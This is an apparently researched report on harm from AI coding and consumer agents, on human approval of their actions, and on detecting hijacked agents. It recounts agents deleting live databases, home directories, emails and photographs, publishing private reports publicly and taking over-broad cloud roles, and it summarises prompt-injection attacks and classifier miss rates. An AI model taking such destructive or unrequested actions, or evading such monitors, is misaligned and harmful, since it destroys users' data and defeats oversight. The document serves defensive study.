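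Honest users are far more common than malicious ones, and their agents make mistakes. Unit 42 suggests that malicious use may not be the largest threat to organisations, because trusted users will often do damage by accident through agents. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, lists 188 cases of damage with no attacker involved. The list doesn't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody has counted the sessions that went well.

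Even a very low rate of serious losses would matter at consumer scale. If 5,000,000 people each give an agent 200 tasks a year, and one task in a million ends in a serious loss, there will be 1,000 such losses a year. That is twice the number of compromises in the earlier hypothetical example of attacks on consumers.

The best data on harmful mistakes in real use come from Anthropic. In May and June 2026, the company collected Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's working database.

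Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested. In auto mode, where an action classifier decides whether to approve each action, the figure was 2.4%. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

It would be wrong to conclude that one manually approved session in sixteen ends in disaster. The percentages are shares of sessions that already looked suspicious, and Anthropic doesn't publish how many it flagged or how many took place. This also affects the comparison. Suppose each mode had 1,000,000 sessions, and the safety system flagged 10,000 of the manual ones and 30,000 of the auto ones. The result would be:

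10,000 × 0.063 = 630 harmful sessions with manual approval

30,000 × 0.024 = 720 harmful sessions in auto mode

Auto mode would then have caused more harm overall, despite its lower percentage. If the system had flagged the same number of sessions in each mode, auto mode would have caused less than half as much harm. Both scenarios are consistent with what Anthropic reports, but they leave out harmful sessions that the system failed to flag.

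Auto mode was still optional at the time, so users also chose their own mode. Some may have stayed with manual approval because they were working on live systems, where mistakes are more serious. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. Or those who switched may have been more experienced and less likely to get into trouble in any mode. A fair test would assign users to modes at random.

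There is good reason to expect some benefit from auto mode, because people often approve dangerous commands, as Anthropic found in a separate experiment with paid testers. But Anthropic used a model to grade its own product, and the data came from programmers. The examples on the severity scale all concern a company's code and databases, so it is unclear how a model using that scale would grade the loss of a family's photographs.

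### Three near misses

Anthropic also describes three actions that the classifier blocked inside the company. In the first, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the second, during a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running together on a cluster of servers). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In the third, someone wanted read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

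After each block, Claude found a safer method or asked the user. Anthropic chose these examples and does not report how many harmful actions the classifier missed, so the examples show what kinds of mistakes happen but not how reliably the classifier stops them.

The first and third mistakes came from trying to be useful. Each time, Claude solved a small problem in a way that gave access to far more people, or granted far more power, than the task required. A consumer's agent could easily do something similar. If a video is too large to email, the agent might post it at a public link, and the parents who wanted to send it to a grandmother might not realise that strangers can watch it.

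### A deleted database and two sets of deleted files

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jeremy Crane, said a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it in a single request, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The outage lasted 30 hours and also hurt Crane's customers.

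The hosting company, Railway, gave its account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and decided that a deletion would help. It found a Railway access token in a file on the user's machine. Railway offered tokens limited to one project, but this one gave access to the whole account. Data deleted through Railway's website remained recoverable for 48 hours, but the agent used an older programming interface that deleted data immediately.

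This is another case of ambient authority. Nobody had given the agent the token for its task, but the agent could read the file that held it, and Railway's system treated the request like any other with a valid token. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware, and extended the 48-hour delay to the older interface. Abdelwahab says that Railway's customers used to be mostly engineers, but that many now have much less experience and arrive through an agent. Some of the people who could have this accident are therefore developers only in that their agent writes software for them.

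In August, the programmer Sebastien Guillemot lost a 700-gigabyte home directory, the folder that holds a user's files. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* explains that he had asked Claude for a script to delete old temporary files. While testing it, Claude confirmed that the script refused to delete the home directory. But the cleanup step after the test used the same variable name, which still pointed to the home directory, so it deleted the directory.

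The third case is less certain because it comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. A developer had told an agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location on the disk. The agent followed them while clearing the test folder and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, according to TechRadar's *I broke something*.

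Guillemot and the Reddit poster could both read code and were using agents for work they understood. Their skill didn't prevent the loss, because each command had a reasonable purpose but the wrong target.

### Deleted mail, photographs and lecture notes

Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 of her emails in February 2026, according to TechBriefly (2026). Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. The agent followed this rule for weeks on a small test inbox, then broke it on her much larger real one. Yue is an AI safety researcher, not a typical consumer, although the mail was personal.

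LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during compaction, when the harness replaces the older parts of a conversation with a summary because the conversation has become too long for the model to process. The summary may have omitted Yue's instruction. That would also explain why the problem didn't appear with the test inbox, which was small and would have kept the conversation too short to need compaction.

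Her instruction was also weaker than it sounds. A permission prompt blocks the command until the user answers, but an instruction to ask first is only text that the model may ignore or lose. Unit 42 makes the same point about developers, many of whom have lost data after explicitly telling an agent not to delete it. A consumer who reads "I'll check with you first" in a chat window can't easily tell which kind of protection they have.

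The investor Nick Davidov had a more typical household accident. He asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete temporary Office files. While trying to rename a folder, the agent deleted more than 15,000 of her photographs, taken over 15 years, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. They didn't go to the Trash, because the agent used a terminal command. Cowork's virtual machine doesn't protect folders that the user has shared. The story is Davidov's own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* lists it as an allegation.

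In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus after asking Claude to renumber some pages. He got them back through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

### Who can get their data back?

Developers can probably recover more easily than the general public, because most use version control, usually a program called Git, which lets them return to earlier saved versions of a project. They often keep another copy on a service such as GitHub and can download other people's packages again. Members of the public may lose personal files that can't be recreated, such as family photographs.

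The documented cases fit this picture less well than one might expect.

| Who lost data | What they lost | How recovery went |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Company database and attached backups | The hosting company restored it |
| Guillemot | Home directory | He rebuilt most of it from Git, other software records and session logs |
| Reddit poster | 48,218 files | The deletion also destroyed the local Git history |
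| Davidov | Family photographs | Apple's iCloud had kept copies |
| Baude | Lecture notes and syllabus | Dropbox had kept copies |

The family and the professor did better than the Reddit poster because a cloud service had automatically kept copies. Davidov's backup system, Apple's Time Machine, didn't help. Guillemot had no daily backup, even though he used agents all the time. These cases are too few to show which group recovers more often, and they may give too hopeful a view of consumers, because people who lose their files and give up may never appear in the news. Davidov and Baude had an audience, and Davidov had the persistence to get help from Apple.

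The outcome in all five cases depended on whether a copy existed that the agent couldn't delete. Git normally keeps a project's history in a folder beside the files, so a command that deletes the project can delete the history too. PocketOS's backups had a similar weakness because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume (its term for a unit of storage) also deletes the volume's backups. A copy on another service under a different password would have survived both accidents.

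Cloud storage gives consumers only partial protection, because a service that syncs files across devices will normally sync deletions too. A grace period saved the Davidovs. Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com* says users have 30 days to restore a deleted file, and can't restore one they have permanently removed. A developer whose program stops working will notice missing files almost at once, but many people look at old photographs only once a year or so. If an agent deletes a folder on a random day and the owner opens it once a year, the chance that they open it within the 30 days is 30 ÷ 365, or about 8%.

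Employees often have company backups and someone to call for help, but these can fail. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an unconfirmed report that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season.

Backups also don't help with mistakes like the one in Anthropic's first near miss. If an agent publishes a private report or sends a medical letter to the wrong person, the owner still has the original but has lost control over who reads it.

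## Can people be relied on to approve the right commands?

When an agent asks for approval before running a command, the user may be the last check on a hijacked or mistaken agent. This check helps only if the user would refuse a bad command.

### What the user has to work out

Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a folder, and the agent requests permission to find and delete every file ending in ".tmp". The user first has to read the command to see which folder it starts in and whether it includes subfolders. They then have to predict its effects, such as whether the files go to the Trash or are deleted permanently, and decide whether tidying should include deleting anything.

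Programmers are better than most people at reading a command, but they can also miss what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short request to run a project's set-up script. The request looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper covers 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a few of which are also among the 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. The reports can't show how often a prompt prevented damage, because they cover only cases where damage occurred.

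Users know better than anyone what they asked for, but a single approval prompt may not show them whether a command fits that request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into the report. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a user who read the prompt carefully would still have no reason to refuse.

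### One dangerous command among many routine ones

Anthropic published a large test of human approval in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a specially built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

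The testers blocked the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode's action classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved, and allowed 6 that the testers had blocked.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

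If every command had to get past both the classifier and a person, the two together would stop:

137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands

943 ÷ 1,053 ≈ 89.6%

Adding the person therefore raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain is small partly because people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. The testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. Presumably the commands that the classifier missed also looked harmless to people.

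Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about five testers in six approved the dangerous command even when they were fresh.

Claude Code still requires the user to approve actions by hand if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress. Those blocks give the user at least some reason to be suspicious, which the testers didn't have.

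The study's 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of the catch rate for people in general. Anthropic designed the study, sells the classifier, and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers were also working with files that weren't theirs, and a developer whose own work is at stake might look harder. The study compared responses only to dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. A fair comparison also needs the false-alarm rate, which Anthropic measured for the classifier on other data.

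The result also describes typical reviewers rather than careful ones. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* conceded that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and advised against using it to replace careful human review on critical systems.

The study also didn't include any consumers. Its participants were doing a coding job, so we can't tell from their results how a retired teacher would respond to the same prompt, or to one written in plain English.

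### How developers treat their own prompts

Developers using Claude Code on real projects approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The March account put the figure at 93%. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in a thousand were dangerous, so these rates alone don't show that developers are careless. They are worrying mainly because the testers usually approved a command known to be dangerous.

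Many developers turn off some or all approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for the shell, which lets the agent run matching commands without asking. That share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

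Some of these rules are much broader than they look. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter, a program that runs code written in a language such as Python. A developer might add such a rule to avoid repeatedly approving the same small test script. But the rule only checks that the command starts the interpreter, and the agent chooses the code, which can delete a folder, upload a file or start any other program. If both percentages refer to all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote an allow-rule gave the agent almost complete freedom. Auto mode ignores these broad rules because they would let the commands most able to do damage bypass the classifier.

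Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the share who read requests carefully is probably lower than reported.

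The practitioners do make sensible distinctions between requests. About three quarters look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 98.1% are more willing to grant read-only access. That preference protects them from accidental damage but helps less against data theft, since an agent has to read private data before sending it anywhere.

Nearly a third of the practitioners surveyed said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, so the same person may review commands less carefully at home. In the same survey, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. A consumer assistant needs that access to be useful, so its customers must grant what most of these practitioners say they would refuse.

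### What happens when non-programmers decide

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions it attempted, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading recent bank transactions and permanently deleting an old work timesheet. There was no attacker, and every prompt described the action in plain language.

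One group had to decide on all 18 actions. Its members spent about eight seconds on each and approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, but consumers aren't necessarily better reviewers than professionals, because problems were much easier to spot in Yan's study. Its participants answered only 18 prompts, more than a third of which were for something nobody had requested, and they didn't have to interpret a command.

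An unrequested action isn't necessarily harmful, either. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the approval rate falls to 32.4%. Still, 12 of the 34 let the assistant read private messages unrelated to the day's tasks.

A second group reviewed only ten actions, including all seven unrequested ones, because a model approved the other eight automatically. Even with fewer prompts, this group approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions. The session was too short to show whether fewer prompts would help over weeks of use, when fatigue matters more.

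Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media, split them into groups of 20, and showed each group a different kind of prompt. Each person judged six unsafe and six harmless requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
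| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the auditor example, the last kind of prompt shows that the attachment was built from raw invoices and would go to the auditor. The original instruction to send only totals appears above this, so the reviewer can compare the two.

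Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising those facts is less certain. After adjustment, the last row had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the row before it, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Real users see far fewer unsafe requests, so they have less reason to stay alert.

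The better prompt also takes twice as long to answer as the short one. A developer who answered 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27, and many developers would presumably switch the prompts off. A consumer who sees three a day could easily spare the time. The volunteers always saw accurate statements of the combined effect, but in practice software would have to produce them, and the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to do this missed about one violation in ten.

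Older research suggests that the same problems occur with other software. Hossain and colleagues cite work from 2012 that found few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to computer warnings after seeing them repeatedly. Agent commands are harder to judge, because a phone permission usually covers something familiar, such as the camera, while an agent's next command may be one the user has never seen.

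### Is it fair to ask consumers to spot an attack?

When Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026, its help page told users to monitor the agent for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison objected that it was unfair to ask this of people who aren't programmers. PromptArmor made a similar complaint after demonstrating its file-theft attack on Cowork. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that the firm also pointed out that Anthropic warned users not to share sensitive files while encouraging them to let Cowork organise their desktops, where many people keep such files.

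Anthropic justifies the advice by saying that its defences can't reduce the chance of a successful attack to zero, and that the damage depends largely on the access the user has granted. Willison accepts the first point and credits the company with being honest about it.

The original tip was still on the help page in November 2026, but Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* now also says that users shouldn't expect to validate every command. It tells them to look for broader signs, such as the agent opening files or websites they never mentioned or the task growing beyond the request. This is better advice for consumers because it relies on their knowledge of the task rather than of the shell.

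Users can only notice these signs if they are watching. Cowork's scheduled tasks can run while the user is asleep, and Anthropic warns that a hijacked agent might act before the user notices. PromptArmor's attack uploaded a file with one command, so a user who pressed stop as soon as the command appeared could still have been too late.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how often people notice a compromised agent. They had 303 participants use agents for tasks such as ranking job applicants and answering email, without telling them that the agents were compromised. In the email task, the agent leaked private information in a reply and then deleted the reply. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted an answer of "unsure" as noticing.

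Only 8.6% of participants noticed anything when the warning was a single notice at the start. The figure was 20.0% when every answer carried a small reminder, and 25.0% when an alert interrupted the user after suspicious output. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the overall finding that most people noticed nothing. Some attacks also left few visible signs. For example, an applicant could change a ranking by hiding instructions in a CV, and the result would still look like an ordinary list.

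Technical expertise didn't help. With only the opening notice, 6.8% of the technical professionals noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the other participants. This difference amounts to a few people, too few to support the researchers' suggestion that expertise is harmful, but the result means that Willison's objection applies to programmers too. Before the tasks, about three quarters of participants had felt confident that they could recognise problems with an AI system.

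A warning like Anthropic's is useful if it persuades someone not to connect a folder of tax returns, but much less useful for catching an attack in progress. The same help page also says that users remain responsible for everything the agent does on their behalf, including messages and purchases. A consumer could therefore be blamed for missing something that most people in this experiment missed.

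The page also recommends manual approval for sensitive accounts, unfamiliar tools and actions that are hard to undo. This may be sound advice for a person who sees few prompts and cares about the outcome. However, the page describes Cowork's automatic safety check as part of the "Automatically approve" mode. If switching to manual approval turns that check off, users could lose the more reliable of the two safeguards in the riskiest cases. The tester study isn't conclusive for consumers, but it is a good reason to keep both manual approval and the automatic check.

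Cowork's separate prompt before permanent deletion seems more promising because it appears rarely and anyone can understand what it means to delete a file forever. However, the prompt doesn't apply when the agent deletes a file by clicking through an app on the user's screen.

### Are plans easier to judge than commands?

Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently pay more attention to plans. A plan arrives while the user is still thinking about the task and is usually in ordinary language. A consumer can judge a plan such as "I will move invoices into folders by year and delete duplicates" without knowing any commands.

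Many of the rejections in the 39% probably came from users who just wanted the work done differently, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous plans users stopped. Rejecting a plan is still valuable because it can rule out a whole approach, whereas if a user refuses only one command, the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing a command and rejecting a plan.

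But a plan can't reveal an attack that the agent hasn't met yet. In the 0din demonstration, an honest plan would have been to install the project and get it running, which any developer would have approved. The attack came later, through an error message. Approving a plan also offers little protection against mistakes the agent makes in carrying it out. Davidov could have approved a sensible plan for organising his wife's desktop and still have lost her photographs.

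Approving a plan therefore works best against misunderstandings between the user and the agent. To protect against anything else, the software has to compare each later step with the plan and stop the agent when a step departs from it. Without that check, the agent can ignore the plan, just as Summer Yue's agent ignored an instruction when it deleted her email.

People can also set rules in advance. Yan had a third group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, while the group that decided on every action separately blocked about 60%. Both groups felt equally in control.

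The rules did little because participants mostly put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They approved more than the other groups did, and Yan can't explain why. The categories were also broad, so "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride the user wanted.

Private information posed no such conflict, because a "never" rule would have blocked both unrequested attempts to read it without interfering with any necessary task. The participants didn't know that when they set their rules, and only 10 of 35 chose "never". A company using Claude Code can make that choice for its employees by adding rules that block an action even when a user asks for it. Consumers have to choose for themselves or rely on the vendor's default.

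## How can a hijacked or misbehaving agent be detected?

If users rarely notice that an agent has gone wrong, detection depends mostly on software. Software can check what the agent reads, each action it proposes, the programs and files on the machine, the network traffic, the agent's settings, and the vendor's records across many accounts. Later checks often have more evidence, but by then the harm may already be done.

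The table shows who normally runs each check. The consumer column is mostly inferred from how the products work.

| What the check covers | Developers | Employees | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming content | The agent's vendor | The agent's vendor | The agent's vendor |
| Proposed actions | The vendor's classifier, unless the developer turns it off | The vendor's classifier, under the employer's settings | The vendor's classifier |
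| Programs and files | The developer, if anyone | The security team | Antivirus software at best |
| Network traffic | The developer, if anyone | The security team | The vendor for cloud agents, otherwise usually nobody |
| Settings | The developer | An administrator | Mostly the vendor |
| Activity across accounts | The vendor | The vendor, and the employer for approved agents | The vendor |

### Scanning what the agent reads

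In Claude Code's auto mode, a probe on Anthropic's servers scans files, web pages and command output before the agent receives them. If a passage looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to distrust the passage and keep to the user's request, as Anthropic explained in March 2026. The passage stays in the conversation, so the defence depends on the agent heeding the warning.

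Scanning the text an agent reads is the earliest chance to catch an injection, but it only works if the injection looks like one. A forged approval looks like ordinary office mail. A scanner would also find little in any single message of the emergency-contact attack that Chen and colleagues spread across three apps. When an agent deletes the wrong folder by mistake, there may be no suspicious text to find.

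In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) report tests at Uber, the ride-hailing company, of LlamaFirewall, a guardrail from Meta that classifies prompts with a small model and some fixed rules. On a public set of injection tests, it caught 37 of 38 attacks but also flagged 21 of 55 harmless tasks. On a second set, modelled on Uber's own work and covering many other kinds of attack, it caught only 8 of 42 attacks and flagged 40 of 260 harmless tasks. The researchers had built a competing system and used LlamaFirewall's default settings, so a well-tuned version might do better.

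### Checking each action before it runs

In March 2026, the action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code allows tools that only read or search, and edits to files inside the project folder, without sending them to the classifier. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes elsewhere on the disk, unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule.

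The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't argue for a bad decision, and removes tool results because an attacker's text would appear in them.

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a login page, and a file in the project contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation". If the agent follows that instruction, the classifier receives the developer's request and the command that uploads the passwords, but not the file. The mismatch between the request and the command is enough to justify a block.

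If the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, a classifier that doesn't see the tool results can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up. The 0din attack would probably also be hard to catch this way, because its harmful text arrived only after the set-up command had started.

The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly checks every action the classifier receives and gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model evaluates the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

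| | Safe actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Exfiltration attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The safe actions came from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. The overeager actions were 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and the exfiltration attempts were 1,000 artificial ones. The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

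In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a developer who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. A consumer's request to "clean up my photos" is at least as ambiguous.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tried to defeat the classifier. In a two-week pilot, it inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo tested the new version on those attacks and on others that Anthropic had never been given. According to Anthropic, the miss rate across both sets fell from 12%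 to 7%.

That figure includes attacks Anthropic had worked on, which probably makes the classifier look better than it is. On unseen attacks, which are better evidence, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic doesn't say whether the changes also made the classifier block more safe actions. It also warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in normal use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses.

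Muse's Sentinel does a similar job for consumers. It can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's launch announcement gives no error rates for Sentinel, which readers would need to compare it with auto mode.

### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues reported a far worse result for auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026). They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the job were not. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the paper, lists the four tasks they used: cleaning up branches (parallel versions of a project), cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old build files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how much an action could affect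 and how risky the setting was.

Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6, took 253 actions that changed something. A Claude Opus model, with human checks, judged whether each went beyond what the user had authorised. Of the 142 actions judged to have done so, auto mode blocked 27 and missed 115 (81.0%).

The published figures imply that 51 of the 115 misses were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. When the agents couldn't find the usual command for a job, they often edited a file to get the same effect. The other 64 misses were actions that the classifier checked and allowed. It allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it checked and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

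Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tests used very different material. The benchmark puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side and leaves the boundary between them vague in the request. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had later flagged one, so they probably included more obvious mistakes. Apollo's attacks were malicious, and a command that uploads passwords is easier to recognise than a clean-up that goes slightly too far.

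The 81% isn't a miss rate for hijacked agents, and the test predates the changes Anthropic made after Apollo's attacks. But ordinary people often make vague requests. "Tidy my downloads folder", for example, doesn't say whether the agent may delete anything. In that respect, the benchmark may resemble consumer use more than Anthropic's data do, even though its tasks are for programmers.

The exemption for file edits also fits developers better than consumers. Anthropic justifies it by saying that developers can review changes through version control, but most people don't use version control for their letters and tax papers. If Anthropic's consumer apps use the same exemption, an agent could overwrite those files without the classifier checking the edits.

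Some damage is easier to undo than to predict. The test software in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on approving coding agents' actions, rolls back a command if the approval step blocks it. But neither a rollback nor a backup can undo a leak once private data has left the machine.

### When nearly every alarm is false

Even a small share of false alarms can overwhelm reviewers if attacks are rare. Suppose one million consumers have agents that each make 50 tool calls a day, and one call in a million is part of an attack. A classifier that blocks 0.4% of safe calls and catches 83% of attack calls would block about 200,000 safe calls a day and catch about 42 of the 50 attack calls. These are Anthropic's March rates, which come from programmers' sessions and from overeager actions rather than real attacks.

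1,000,000 × 50 = 50,000,000 calls a day

50,000,000 × 0.004 = 200,000 false alarms

50,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 50 attacks

50 × 0.83 ≈ 42 real alarms

Only about one alarm in 4,800 would be real. If each alarm took a person one minute to check, the vendor would need more than 400 full-time reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time reading about strangers' harmless activity. The quick check alone would produce more than four million false alarms a day.

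A programming team that makes 20,000 calls a day would get 80 false alarms, which one person could check in under an hour and a half. But each alarm would be just as unlikely to be real. At these rates the team would catch an attack about once every 60 days, and by then the reviewer might well be dismissing alarms out of habit, as people do with permission prompts.

Auto mode avoids most of this work because it doesn't normally send blocks to a person. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer method. A consumer in the example would have one safe action blocked every five days, which is a minor nuisance. Low base rates are therefore a much bigger problem for systems that alert people than for systems that block automatically.

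They also make counts of blocks hard to interpret. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of auto mode sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful in practice, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

### Watching programs and files

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their staff's machines. It records which programs start, which files they open and which connections they make, and raises an alert when a pattern looks like malware. For example, a word processor that starts a shell is suspicious.

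A coding agent and the developer using it both start shells all day. They run the same programs under the same account, so the operating system gives them the same rights. If a command opens a file of passwords, endpoint detection and response (EDR) software may record the same event whether the developer typed the command, the agent needed the file for its task, or the agent was following a hidden instruction to steal it.

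Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, make part of this argument precise. They studied how to find unapproved agents on work machines, a simpler task than finding hijacked ones. They describe a program p by two kinds of evidence:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

β is behaviour, such as the programs it starts and the timing of its connections. ι is identity, such as its product name and the names of the services it contacts. Take an agent a and an ordinary script b that behaves identically but contacts a package site instead of an AI model. Since β(a) = β(b), any detector f that uses only behaviour must give both the same result:

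f(a) = f(b)

If an agent and a harmless script behave the same way, a detector that looks only at behaviour must either miss the agent or wrongly flag the script. Canale and Soulis call such a pair "behavioural twins". In their test, two simple behavioural rules flagged every harmless twin. Their own detector, which also uses identity, flagged none of the twins and found each of 12 artificial agents in most runs. They used one Windows computer and built the agents themselves, so the test shows where each kind of evidence fails but doesn't measure how well their detector would work in a real company. A more detailed behavioural detector might find timing differences that the simple rules ignore.

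Checking an agent's identity helps much less once an approved agent has been hijacked. A hijacked copy of Claude Code has the same name and account as an uncompromised one and uses the same AI service. Its behaviour may differ by only one file access and one network connection. To tell them apart, a detector needs information about what the user asked for.

In Uber's system, a small program on each laptop reads the logs from Claude Code, Cursor and Cline every hour and matches the user's requests with the agent's reasoning and tool calls. If someone asks for a summary of a work ticket, and the agent reads login keys and contacts an outside site, the mismatch appears in the record. One model screens the sessions, and a stronger model with access to the tools' source code and company policies investigates the suspicious ones.

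Li and colleagues report that, in their own benchmark, the system detected 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks. With that sample size, the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.2% (the approximate 95% upper limit, 3/260). At Uber's volume of more than 10,000 sessions a day, that would mean over 100 false alarms a day. The system caught only one of five attacks that misused permissions, which may look the most like normal work.

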